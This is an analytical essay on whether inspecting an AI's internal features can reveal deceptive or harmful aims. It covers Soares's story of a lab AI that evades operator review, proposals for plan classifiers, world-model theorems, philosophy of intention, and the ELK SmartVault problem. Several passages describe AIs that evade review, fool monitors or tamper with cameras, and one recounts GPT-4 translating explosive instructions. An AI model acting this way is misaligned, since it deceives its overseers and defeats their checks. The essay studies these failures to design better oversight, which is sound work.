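If the AI has one unit of effort to divide and success equals effort, an even split scores log 0.5 + log 0.5 ≈ −1.39. Putting 0.9 into laboratory work and 0.1 into honesty scores about −2.41, and the score falls without limit as the effort put into honesty approaches zero. The AI would therefore never give up honesty altogether, however useful that might be in the laboratory. The formula shows that a stable agent can have two competing desires, but not that training would produce such an agent.

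The other commenter thought it probably wouldn't, because inventing a technology is a definite goal, while "avoid deception" forbids a huge and irregular range of behaviour. Developers would probably train the AI to pursue the technology and penalise whatever simple kinds of deception they could detect. The AI would end up with one real goal and a collection of reflexes, and on reflection it would be more likely to treat the reflexes as faults than as values. A third participant objected that nobody can define poetry precisely either, yet language models have learned to write it. The reply was that models learned poetry as part of the general task of predicting text, and that a slightly wrong idea of deception, unlike one of poetry, could be dangerous in a capable system.

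Byrnes didn't claim to know how to give an AI the desire he described. He called it a really bad plan to punish deceptive motives and reward helpful ones. To the AI, punishment for deception looks the same as punishment for getting caught. Such punishment might also make the question "is this plan deceptive?" unpleasant, so that the AI would avoid asking it, much as people avoid looking for their own mistakes.

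His reply challenges the stronger version of premise 1, because evading review no longer serves an AI that wants to be honest. But it doesn't help the case for monitoring harm concepts. An AI that keeps checking its plans for deception has to think about deception often, so a monitor would probably flag it repeatedly, just as Claude 3 Sonnet's general harm feature was active during a refusal. The monitor would flag the reflex-driven AI in Soares's story less often, because that AI can't think about deception at all.

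### Checking the whole plan

Another proposal in the discussion challenges premise 4. The AI could have a classifier that evaluates whole plans and heavily penalizes deceptive ones, instead of a filter that deletes individual thoughts. The classifier would also evaluate plans about how to think. A plan to find something with the same results as deception that doesn't technically count as deception would itself count as deceptive. Before approving a plan in any form, the classifier would translate it back and forth and evaluate it from several angles.

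The commenter who suggested this compared the AI to a business whose owners refuse to break certain rules. Someone proposes that they describe their work as a path through a set of points, let a computer find the best path, and hire contractors to carry out whatever steps it suggests. That way, the owners wouldn't be doing anything wrong themselves. A colleague sees that this is just a way around the rules, and says they shouldn't do it unless they can check that the path doesn't require the contractors to break the rules. The colleague objects because of the method's purpose, without having examined any of the steps.

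Critics replied that a powerful AI finds solutions by searching widely, and that a wide search will often find deceptive ones because they work. If the classifier blocks every search that might find one, the AI won't be able to do much, but if it blocks only some, the AI can still find deceptive solutions through the others. Another critic added that a check whose form is fixed during training will eventually fall behind the AI's growing abilities. To keep up, the AI would have to apply its full intelligence to the check, and getting it to do that is as hard as giving it any other goal.

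The commenter who made the proposal accepted much of this. The proposed system would, like Byrnes's, use its intelligence to avoid deception, and it would also work to improve its own classifier. The commenter found Soares's view quite plausible but still hoped that honesty was a natural enough goal for careful early training to instil.

In the laboratory story, the classifier would also need information that the AI's training has removed. To recognise that waiting for Thursday is a way to avoid scrutiny, it must be able to use the fact that the delays come from people reading the messages. A classifier for whole plans would therefore work better in an AI that is free to think about operator review, so developers who want such a classifier should be wary of training those thoughts away.

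Another commenter's reply relies on this freedom. The commenter argues that deception is a relation between the AI and a person, so the AI can treat a deceived operator as a bad consequence and avoid it through ordinary planning, just as it avoids a failed experiment. The commenter thus accepts premise 1 but draws the opposite conclusion from it. If harm lies in consequences, a planner that predicts them well is well placed to avoid harm, whatever abstract format it has used along the way.

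The reply works only if the AI predicts what people will come to believe and cares about them. The AI that read the village council's letter and ran the pumps anyway could predict but didn't care. If an AI does both, its internal activity will include some representation of the people its plan affects. An inspector would then have more to read than in Soares's story, though the plan is safe because of how much the AI cares about those people.

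### Ignorance or indifference

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, thought that most people who want non-deceptive AI intend to train it to report its internal states faithfully, not just to penalise deceptive behaviour. He suggested that a story about an AI trained that way would convince them more. He also read the existing story as one in which the AI fails to understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem his organisation was already aware of.

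Soares replied that he had met researchers at major companies who did seem to think that penalising deception might be enough. He did not mean the essay to criticise attempts to make an AI report what it knows, and said that solving that problem in the worst case would teach researchers something about his own. But he rejected Xu's reading, arguing that even an AI that understands itself perfectly may not care about reporting what it understands. Training it to report honestly could fail in the same way as training it not to deceive, because its honesty might not keep pace with its other abilities.

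Xu's reading fits most of the story better. The AI is wrong about the 200-year delay. It doesn't know that the delays are reviews, or that its solution makes a review less careful. If someone explained all this, it would have no reason for the plan, since the accident it was trying to prevent was never going to happen. Soares's answer fits a later stage, which the story only begins to describe. The AI translates its solution from the graph back into ordinary terms and is surprised to find that every thought still makes sense. It had assumed it was missing some knowledge. Now it starts to investigate why its thoughts fail on certain topics, and treats those failures as something to fix.

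A monitor would face different problems at these two stages. While the AI doesn't realise that its plan evades review, none of its thoughts represent the evasion as such, so a search for harm concepts finds nothing. But an explanation could correct its mistake. Once the AI understands what it is doing and doesn't care, an explanation won't help, but an inspector might find its knowledge that the plan evades review. The story's case that a monitor would stay silent is therefore strongest when the AI is confused. It applies equally to an AI that understands and doesn't care only if there is some reason to think that this knowledge would stay in a form the monitor can't recognise.

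Xu's remaining question was why the AI, when its direct thoughts were blocked, would resort to anything as elaborate as a graph search instead of a more mundane workaround. Soares called this a fair question and didn't claim to have settled it. A mundane workaround might be more likely, but it might also be easier to detect, because it would probably use more of the ordinary concepts that developers had in mind when they built the detector.

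Soares calls the story unlikely, implausible and too specific, and he expects the thoughts of real AIs to be stranger and harder to read. He still thinks it captures something general. An AI that solves hard problems has to organise its thinking somehow, and any set of tools good enough for the job can be combined in many ways. If developers fixed the weakness in his example, a different set of tools would have a different weakness. This is a reason to doubt any claim that a particular fix must be sufficient, but it is not evidence that an AI would easily find the next weakness or that developers would fail to notice when it did.

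### Two ways out

Soares thinks it's possible to solve the problem. One solution is to build an AI whose goals, including the smaller goals it sets itself along the way, are never better served by deceiving its operators. However hard such an AI thought about whether to deceive them, it would correctly decide not to. Byrnes's honest AI would be an example if its desire for honesty were strong enough.

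The alternative is to ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that lets it notice and exploit the benefits of deception. Soares believes people have this in mind when they expect honesty to be easy to train. He thinks it is possible in principle, but only if developers understand the AI's mind far better than they would need to just to penalise deceptive outputs. They would have to know which patterns of thought the AI has and how it is combining them, and notice when harmless patterns begin to add up to something deceptive.

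He suggests that developers could allow the AI to think only about approved subjects. They could also have it alert its operators whenever a clever new combination of thoughts sharply raises its predicted chance of success. A large team of people who understand AI psychology would then review each case. This alert doesn't need a list of harm concepts, but the AI must represent how close it is to success. The AI in the laboratory story does so even while its thoughts about the operators are blocked, because the graph it searches has a point marked as the goal.

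## The claim that a capable planner must represent what it aims at

Defenders of monitoring would expect any capable planner to mark its goal somewhere, as the AI in Soares's story does on its graph. A distant, specific outcome is hard to reach, so a planner that reliably reaches one must keep track of it while choosing its actions.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with five options at each, giving about 95 trillion possible sequences (5²⁰). If 1,000 of them work, a planner that picks at random succeeds about once in 95 billion attempts. If a planner succeeds nine times in ten, something must favour the sequences that work. If the planner also finds a way round an obstacle that appears at step 12, whatever favours those sequences must depend on the situation at that step and on where the remaining options lead.

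This intuition combines two claims. One is that the planner has an outcome representation, which stands for the result it seeks and influences its choices. The other is that it has a world model, which is information that predicts how its actions will change its environment. The theorems in this area are mostly about world models. The intuition also assumes that the planner itself does the selecting, rather than, for example, the training process that produced it.

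### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind is more than fifty years old. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, that responds to events in the rest of a system. *S* is the state of that system, *R* is the regulator's response, and *Z* is the outcome, which *S* and *R* determine together. An optimal regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

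H(Z) = − Σ p(z) · log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

All the responses an optimal regulator gives in any one state of the system must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator wouldn't be optimal. It can therefore use just one response for each state without doing any worse. Conant and Ashby count the resulting rule as a model of the system because it maps the system's states onto the regulator's responses. They concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

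Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem proves much less than their paper's title claims. A roof keeps a floor dry by staying in place whether or not it rains. It qualifies as a model of the weather because a rule assigns a response to each kind of weather, even though that response is always "stay". The theorem also judges regulators by entropy, which measures only how predictable the outcome is, so a device that flooded the floor every day would be just as optimal. Conant and Ashby noted that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they considered all of these "unnecessarily complex". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that more than 1,700 works cite the paper and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

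In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) called the title and summary of the theorem's original paper misleading. He pointed out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copied what it saw would count as a model. He first changed the theorem so that the regulator sees only evidence about the state and tries to maximise expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had worked out the probability of each state and based its response on those probabilities alone, but it could behave this way without calculating them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) covers a version of this result in which the outcome can depend partly on chance.

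Wentworth added a memory so that the regulator itself would contain a model. Suppose the morning shift at a waterworks reads the upstream gauges and leaves a note for the afternoon shift, which learns only later what it has to decide. If the decision is always whether to close a particular gate when a flood is more likely than not, the note needs only one word. But if the afternoon shift might face any of a thousand decisions, each depending on a different probability of flooding, the note has to give the probability fairly exactly. If the note must also be as short as possible, it should contain only that probability.

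Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator must store some of the early information until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can pose enough different problems that any difference in the early probabilities would matter for at least one of them.

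The regulator's stored information must then correspond one-to-one with the probabilities that the early evidence supports. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. But real networks are neither perfectly optimal nor perfectly economical. A one-to-one correspondence also allows any code, so the note could be in a cipher that no inspector can read. And the note is about the river, so it doesn't reveal what the afternoon shift wants to achieve.

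### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that bears on an old dispute in AI, without assuming that the agent is perfect or has limited memory. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal representation of the world.

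Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with probability P_ss′(a), or *P* for short. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. A world model is a set of estimates P̂ that are close to the true probabilities. This is a narrow use of the term. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can even be seen as implicitly containing a world model.

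The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of *n* such sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

For every goal up to depth *n*, an agent with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would repair the machine or report it 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time.

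Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe what such an agent does under different goals can work out every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

The theorem holds for any architecture and any training method. The estimates become more accurate as the agent fails less often or can pursue deeper goals. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. For example, the bound is the same with δ = 0.9 and n = 901 as with δ = 0.1 and n = 101.

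### How the agent's choices reveal the probabilities

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a pump jams on 30% of starts, and someone wants to find this number from the agent's behaviour. The agent must start the pump ten times, and can satisfy its goal in either of two ways:

- Press the green button first, and then see at most *k* jams.
- Press the red button first, and then see more than *k* jams.

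The agent has to start the same pump in the same state every time, so it can't affect the number of jams. It can only choose the more likely alternative, and its first action reveals which one it chose.

| k | Chance of at most k jams | Chance of more than k jams | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green |
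| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

A perfect agent switches from red to green at k = 3, so the estimate is 3/10 = 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because the wrong bet at k = 2 or k = 3 would reduce its chance of success by more than a third from the best possible. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

Each attempt to start the pump takes two sub-goals, one for returning to the right state and starting the pump, and one for the result. Pressing the button adds one more, so a goal with *N* attempts has depth 2N + 1.

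With n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, and δ = 0.1, the error for P = 0.5 is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the agent's choices must distinguish an even chance from a chance of one in three. For P = 0.01, the error is at most √(0.0198/90), or about 0.015. This is more than P, so the estimate might be zero.

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening at each attempt, there is a 60.5% chance that it won't happen in 50 attempts. "At most *k* disasters" is therefore a better bet than "more than *k*" for every *k* from 0 up, so an agent that thought the disaster impossible would choose correctly every time. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth or any failures at all may not have to learn some rare transitions. With a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the bound on the error in a transition's estimated probability falls below the true probability *P* only at depths above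 221 when *P* is one in a hundred, and above about 2.2 million when *P* is one in a million.

Such ignorance could still be dangerous. If each run of the pumps had an independent 1% chance of emptying a village's well, a factory that ran them 500 times would have a 99.3% chance of emptying it at least once. But an agent that had to be able to empty the well on request would need some way to do it, so rare transitions are a bigger problem for detecting side effects than for detecting aims.

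### The experiment, and agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the betting method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The method used only the agents' choices. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 600, it fell from 0.155 to 0.031.

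All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method for extracting a model still worked when their average failure rate was fairly low. Increasing the depth of the goals beyond about 100 helped little, presumably because the agents' own knowledge had become the limit. But these agents had learned explicit models from experience and used them to plan, so the experiment supports the extraction method but provides no evidence that an agent built without a model would develop one.

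The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model, so a better proof wouldn't help. Suppose such an agent has two pumps and must fill a tank at the next step. It needs to know which pump is more likely to work, but not how likely. If the two are equally good, either choice is optimal whether the chance of success is 0, 0.5 or 1, so that chance can't be inferred from the agent's choices. An agent like this could do a great deal of damage over many steps without containing any prediction of it. But it wouldn't be aiming at the damage, so the defenders' intuition doesn't apply to it.

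### Randomised agents and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always knows which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomness makes the bets less informative. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between green and red will always have at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the pump. Cifuentes's result therefore requires δ to be less than 0.5. For *N* attempts, the error is at most

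√( 2P(1−P)·L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1−δ) / (1−2δ) )

With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the two results compare as follows:

| True probability P | Largest error, agent that never randomises | Largest error, agent that may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.049 |

An agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting at random, but the guarantee becomes weaker, especially for rare events.

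Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment, or none of it. An agent can contain a model of a world in which every state looks the same to it, because the bets don't require it to find its way around. It can wander at random until it happens to start the pump in the right state often enough, and it needs knowledge only for the first decision, between green and red. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if agents were penalized for slowness.

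The goals in this version refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the theorem would not hold, because in a world where every state looks the same, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. The theorem therefore depends on what counts as success. This matters for monitoring because an AI that only has to produce certain readings on its own instruments may not need to know about anything else.

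Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't have to be nearly as general as the original theorem assumed. The original bets involve many alternatives, since exactly 25 jams in 50 starts can occur in about 126 trillion orders. But goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as either one jam or a run of *r* starts without any.

### From the theorem to something an inspector can find

Because a network computes its choices from its activations, Richens and colleagues conclude that the activations of any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model. This is the strongest theoretical support for the defenders' position, but a monitor needs much more than this result.

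The information doesn't have to be a readable feature. An agent could store its bets about the pump as a list: red, red, red, green, green, and so on. The list implies that the probability of a jam is about 0.3, but no part of it represents that number. Philosophers call content explicit when an identifiable internal state carries it, and tacit when it shows only in how the whole system behaves. The theorem holds in both cases. It also combines an agent's choices under many goals, whereas a monitor watches one run, in which the agent might use just one entry.

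A defender could reply that no capable agent works from such a list. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a network can't store a separate answer for each and must compute its answers from something more compact. This makes an explicit model more plausible, but neither theorem proves that one exists or that its parts would match concepts an inspector knows.

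*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that keep themselves or their surroundings within acceptable limits, as a thermostat keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. It proves that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having a "model", meaning beliefs about its environment that it updates as new information comes in. These beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and another observer might attribute different ones to the same device. They may also be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. Because the theorem holds even for a thermostat, it doesn't guarantee that an inspector will find a readable prediction inside a network.

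The agent also doesn't have to use its world model for planning. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved only that the model exists. Some experiments have found networks that do look ahead, but the theorem doesn't imply that they would. The choices an AI makes when given other goals might reveal that it has information about rivers and wells, even if it isn't predicting the level of any well while it draws up today's pumping schedule.

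The theorem has a similar problem with the aim, because the agent receives its goal as an input chosen by the tester. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning starts from a model and a goal and finds a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a model and finds the goal. Their method starts from a policy and a goal and finds the model, so it assumes the goal, which is what a safety inspector most wants to discover. If training had given an AI a goal of its own, the theorem wouldn't show where in the network that goal was, or whether it was stored in any one place.

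The guarantee also covers only the goals at which the agent is competent. An AI might be excellent at running a factory and know nothing about the people downstream. The proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes some of the worst outcomes, such as deaths, because they can't be reversed. But Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have a good model and plan badly, in which case a probe on its activations could find knowledge that their method misses because the agent's choices don't reveal it.

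Finally, a world model in their sense predicts outcomes without judging them. It is a table of probabilities, and it lists the probability of an empty well in the same way as that of a full tank. An inspector who had extracted the table could calculate harm with the earlier formula, but would first have to add how well off people are in each state and which action to treat as the default. Richens and colleagues hope that people will use extracted models in this way to check whether an agent's plans are safe. Such a check would work even if the agent had no concept of harm, but the inspector would have to find the predictions, recognise which states they refer to, and decide which of those states are bad.

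### The AI whose river ended at the factory

The theorem doesn't rule out variant A of the river example, in which the AI dries up wells that its model leaves out. If the environment consists of the states that the AI deals with, such as temperatures, prices and the flow past the factory, the wells aren't part of it. If the environment includes the wells, the AI isn't competent at goals that involve them. For example, it couldn't identify which schedules would keep the water at W7 above three metres. Its failure rate might be as high as 1, where the bound is undefined because it requires division by zero.

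Suppose instead that the factory's owners could name any level for W7, in a wet summer or a dry one, and the AI would reliably produce it. Its choices would then have to carry information about how pumping affects the well, and it would no longer be the AI in variant A. Developers could therefore test which outcomes an AI can bring about on request, and use the results as a guide to what information it must contain. An AI that could deliberately empty the wells in any weather would pass a test on W7 if it tried to. The AI in variant A would fail the test even though the wells would still run dry.

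## Representing an outcome without representing it as harmful

If the defenders are right that a capable planner represents the outcome it aims at, an inspector has something to find, but she might not recognise it. The AI in variant B of the river example predicted that the water at W7 would fall to zero, but nothing in it connected W7 with a village well. People can also bring about terrible outcomes while thinking of them in harmless terms, and philosophers have argued for decades about what such people intend.

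### Acting under a description

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In her best-known example, a man pumps water by moving a handle up and down. He is also contracting certain muscles and tapping out a rhythm. These all describe the same action, but he may intend it only as pumping water. If someone has poisoned the water without his knowledge, he is also poisoning the people who drink it, but not intentionally.

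Asking the man "Why?" brings out the descriptions that matter to him. He moves his arm to work the pump, and he works the pump to fill a tank. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, that the man plans in the reverse order, from the full tank back to his arm. The AI in variant B runs the pumps to replace the chillers, and replaces the chillers to save money. That chain doesn't include "to empty W7", and it couldn't include "to leave a village without water" because the AI has no such description available.

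An inspector who finds a representation of an empty well can't tell from its content whether it is a goal or a forecast. Thompson's entry describes a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down whatever he puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical, but if the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list. The inspector would have to see what the AI does when the well still has water in it. The representation is a goal if the AI pumps harder, and a forecast if the AI revises the representation.

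### Intended and merely foreseen harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the difference between intending and foreseeing a harm with two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The other bombs a military target, knowing this will kill just as many civilians nearby. According to the doctrine, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The benefit must be large enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. A manager who knowingly did what the AI did in variant C couldn't use the doctrine as an excuse, since a lower electricity bill hardly justifies leaving 100 households without water.

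The distinction matters less to someone trying to prevent harm than to someone assigning blame. A monitor that flagged only harmful aims would miss the second pilot, even though the civilians would still die. But aims do affect how an AI responds when circumstances change. If the villagers dug a deeper well, an AI that wanted them to have no water would pump more, while the AI in variant C would carry on as before.

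The philosopher Joshua Knobe also found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. If developers trained a probe for harmful intentions on examples labelled by people, the probe might partly learn what the labellers disapproved of.

### The man stuck in the cave mouth

An intended means is hard to distinguish from a foreseen side effect when the two are very closely connected. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot imagined a party of explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. The others will drown unless they blast him out with a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say "We didn't want to kill him … only to blow him into small pieces" and claim that his death was merely a foreseen consequence.

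Yet the explorers' plan makes sense without any intention to kill. They need the man out of the way, and they would be delighted if he somehow survived the blast. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a similar excuse. A magnate has someone break into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. At his murder trial, the killer argues that he intended only to kill a mammal. "The first mammal" describes the victim neutrally, much as "W7" describes the well.

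Philosophers have proposed several ways to reject such excuses, and they would help an inspector to different degrees.

Foot suggested that anything very close to what someone literally aims at might count as part of the aim, but she recognised that defenders of double effect would find it hard to say how close is close enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. Even a good answer wouldn't help much with variant B, where W7 and the village well are the same hole in the ground but the AI's activations contain no trace of that fact.

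**Harm as a means.** Suppose the first pilot says that he needs the civilians only to appear dead until the war is over. One reply is that he makes them appear dead by killing them, so he does intend to kill them. An inspector could apply this idea by tracing a plan from its actions to its goal and checking whether any step is a harm. This check might catch the pilot but not the explorers, because the man's death does nothing to open the cave.

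**Using people.** Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose. The harm itself need not be useful. The explorers do something to the man in order to escape, which Quinn calls direct agency. An inspector could check whether a plan works by involving people, which requires a concept of people but not of harm. This check would help against the AI in Soares's laboratory story, whose plan worked by changing how operators responded, if the inspector could recognise the operators in the graph. It would miss variant C, where the villagers play no part in saving money. It would also flag much harmless work that involves people, such as teaching and advertising.

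**Everything foreseen.** The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that people intend every consequence they foresee. On this definition, the explorers intend the man's death and the AI in variant C intends the drought. Anscombe objected that this makes people as responsible for side effects as for what they aim at. The objection is serious in ethics, but an inspector who only wants to stop the harm can ignore it and check every prediction the AI makes, though she would still have to recognise that the prediction about W7 describes a harm.

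According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, Anscombe considered it absurd that a bomber could avoid intending to kill innocent people by telling himself that he intended something else. In her view, if he kills them as a means to ending a war, he kills them intentionally, whatever he is thinking. If she is right, and the same is true of AI, a list of active features isn't enough to determine whether a plan intentionally harms anyone. An inspector would also need to know how the plan's steps serve its goal and what they would do in the world.

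### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the rough test for aims into a formal definition. The test is whether the agent would change its plan if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

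They describe the agent's beliefs with a causal model, a diagram in which arrows lead from the agent's decision through various outcomes to its utility, or score. The agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π̂ instead. It intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set *Y* for which

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as π would make it]

The left side is the score the agent expects from what it does. The right side is the score it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in *Y* would happen anyway. If the alternative is then at least as good, the agent chose π for the sake of *Y*.

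The definition also requires that no smaller set pass the same test. For example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. All three belong in *Y*. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but it doesn't belong in *Y* because the inequality holds without it. The full definition fixes each outcome only in the circumstances where the agent meant to cause it, so that lucky accidents don't count.

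In variant B, suppose the AI's score is minus the factory's costs, with these invented figures in thousands of pounds:

| Choice | Electricity | Charge for low water at W7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 40 | 20 | −60 |
| Chillers | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Chillers, if W7 were going to be empty anyway | 100 | 20 | −120 |
| Chillers, if electricity were going to cost 40 anyway | 40 | 0 | −40 |

Guaranteeing that W7 ends up empty makes the chillers a worse choice than before, so the AI doesn't intend to empty it. Guaranteeing the low electricity bill makes the chillers a better choice than the pumps (−40 versus −60), so the AI does intend to save electricity.

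In variant C, the costs are the same and the households don't affect the AI's score, so the AI doesn't intend for them to lose water either. The test identifies why an agent acts but not everything the agent knows about what it is doing, so it gives the same result for variants B and C, although only the AI in C represents the outcome as harmful.

The problem of closeness returns if the AI aims at the empty well itself. Suppose it gets 100 points if W7 is empty and loses 40 for pumping. Pumping then scores 60 and doing nothing scores 0. If W7 were going to be empty anyway, doing nothing would score 100, so the AI would not pump. It therefore intends to empty W7. Suppose the AI also knows that an empty W7 means no water for the village. If the households were certain to lose their water some other way, with W7 still full, doing nothing would still score 0, so the AI would still pump. It therefore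 intends to empty the village's only well but not to leave the village without water.

This follows from a theorem in the paper. An agent can intend an outcome only if the causal model has a path from the agent's decision through that outcome to the agent's score, and the households are not on such a path. Likewise, the explorers do not intend the man's death if the model has separate variables for "the man is out of the way" and "the man is dead". They do intend to blow him to pieces if the model has only the single variable "the man is blown to pieces". The test's result therefore depends on how finely someone has chosen to divide outcomes, which is the question that began the dispute about closeness.

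The definition refers to the agent's own model of the world, which outsiders usually can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts perfectly and departs from an alternative policy only when it strictly gains from doing so. Their example is a game-playing AI whose developers had rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When other researchers put the coin in front of it, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did.

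Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make an explosive, because it stopped helping once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. The researchers offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or it may have known all along and put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness once it saw the name. Its behaviour fits both, but reading its activations might help to decide between them. If a feature for explosives was active during the translation, that would count against the first explanation.

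### Reading the prediction and judging it

Defenders of monitoring can avoid these disputes about intention. If a planner predicts what its plan will do, an inspector can read that prediction and judge whether the outcome is acceptable, so the AI doesn't need a concept of harm. This is a much stronger proposal than looking for active harm concepts, and it would work whether the AI aimed at the harm, foresaw it or had no view about it.

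The inspector first has to find the prediction, which is easy if developers build the AI with a separate component that forecasts each plan's results. It may be much harder in a single network that turns a request directly into a plan. The theorems about world models imply that a sufficiently general agent contains information about its environment, but not that any particular forecast is active while it plans.

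She then has to understand it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, studied this difficulty with the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's moving parts in ways too complicated for people to follow. For each possible plan, a predictor forecasts what a camera will show. People judge the forecasts, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the plan whose forecast looks best.

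A plan could fool the people by replacing the diamond with a fake or by tampering with the camera. The forecast would show a diamond on its pedestal, and the people would approve. But to forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by training a "reporter", an added part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

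Developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Unfortunately, at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases:

- A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that answer.

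They disagree only when the footage would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. In the river example, if a human simulator were asked about the village's water, it might report what the factory's managers would believe after reading their instruments.

Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the direct translator and describe how each could fail. For example, an operator could tamper with the camera and label the results while an observer only watches. If the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might use number 9 while the observer checks 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer would then give wrong answers and lose points. But a reporter that imitates a person who checks all 100 would pass, and would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

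Another idea is to prefer simpler reporters, which works only if the dictionary needed for translation is simpler than a model of everything a person believes. The dictionary grows with the predictor's picture of the world and the person's beliefs don't, so for a large enough predictor the human simulator is simpler. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could get that reward by using the internal state as a source of randomness for choosing among answers a person would find plausible.

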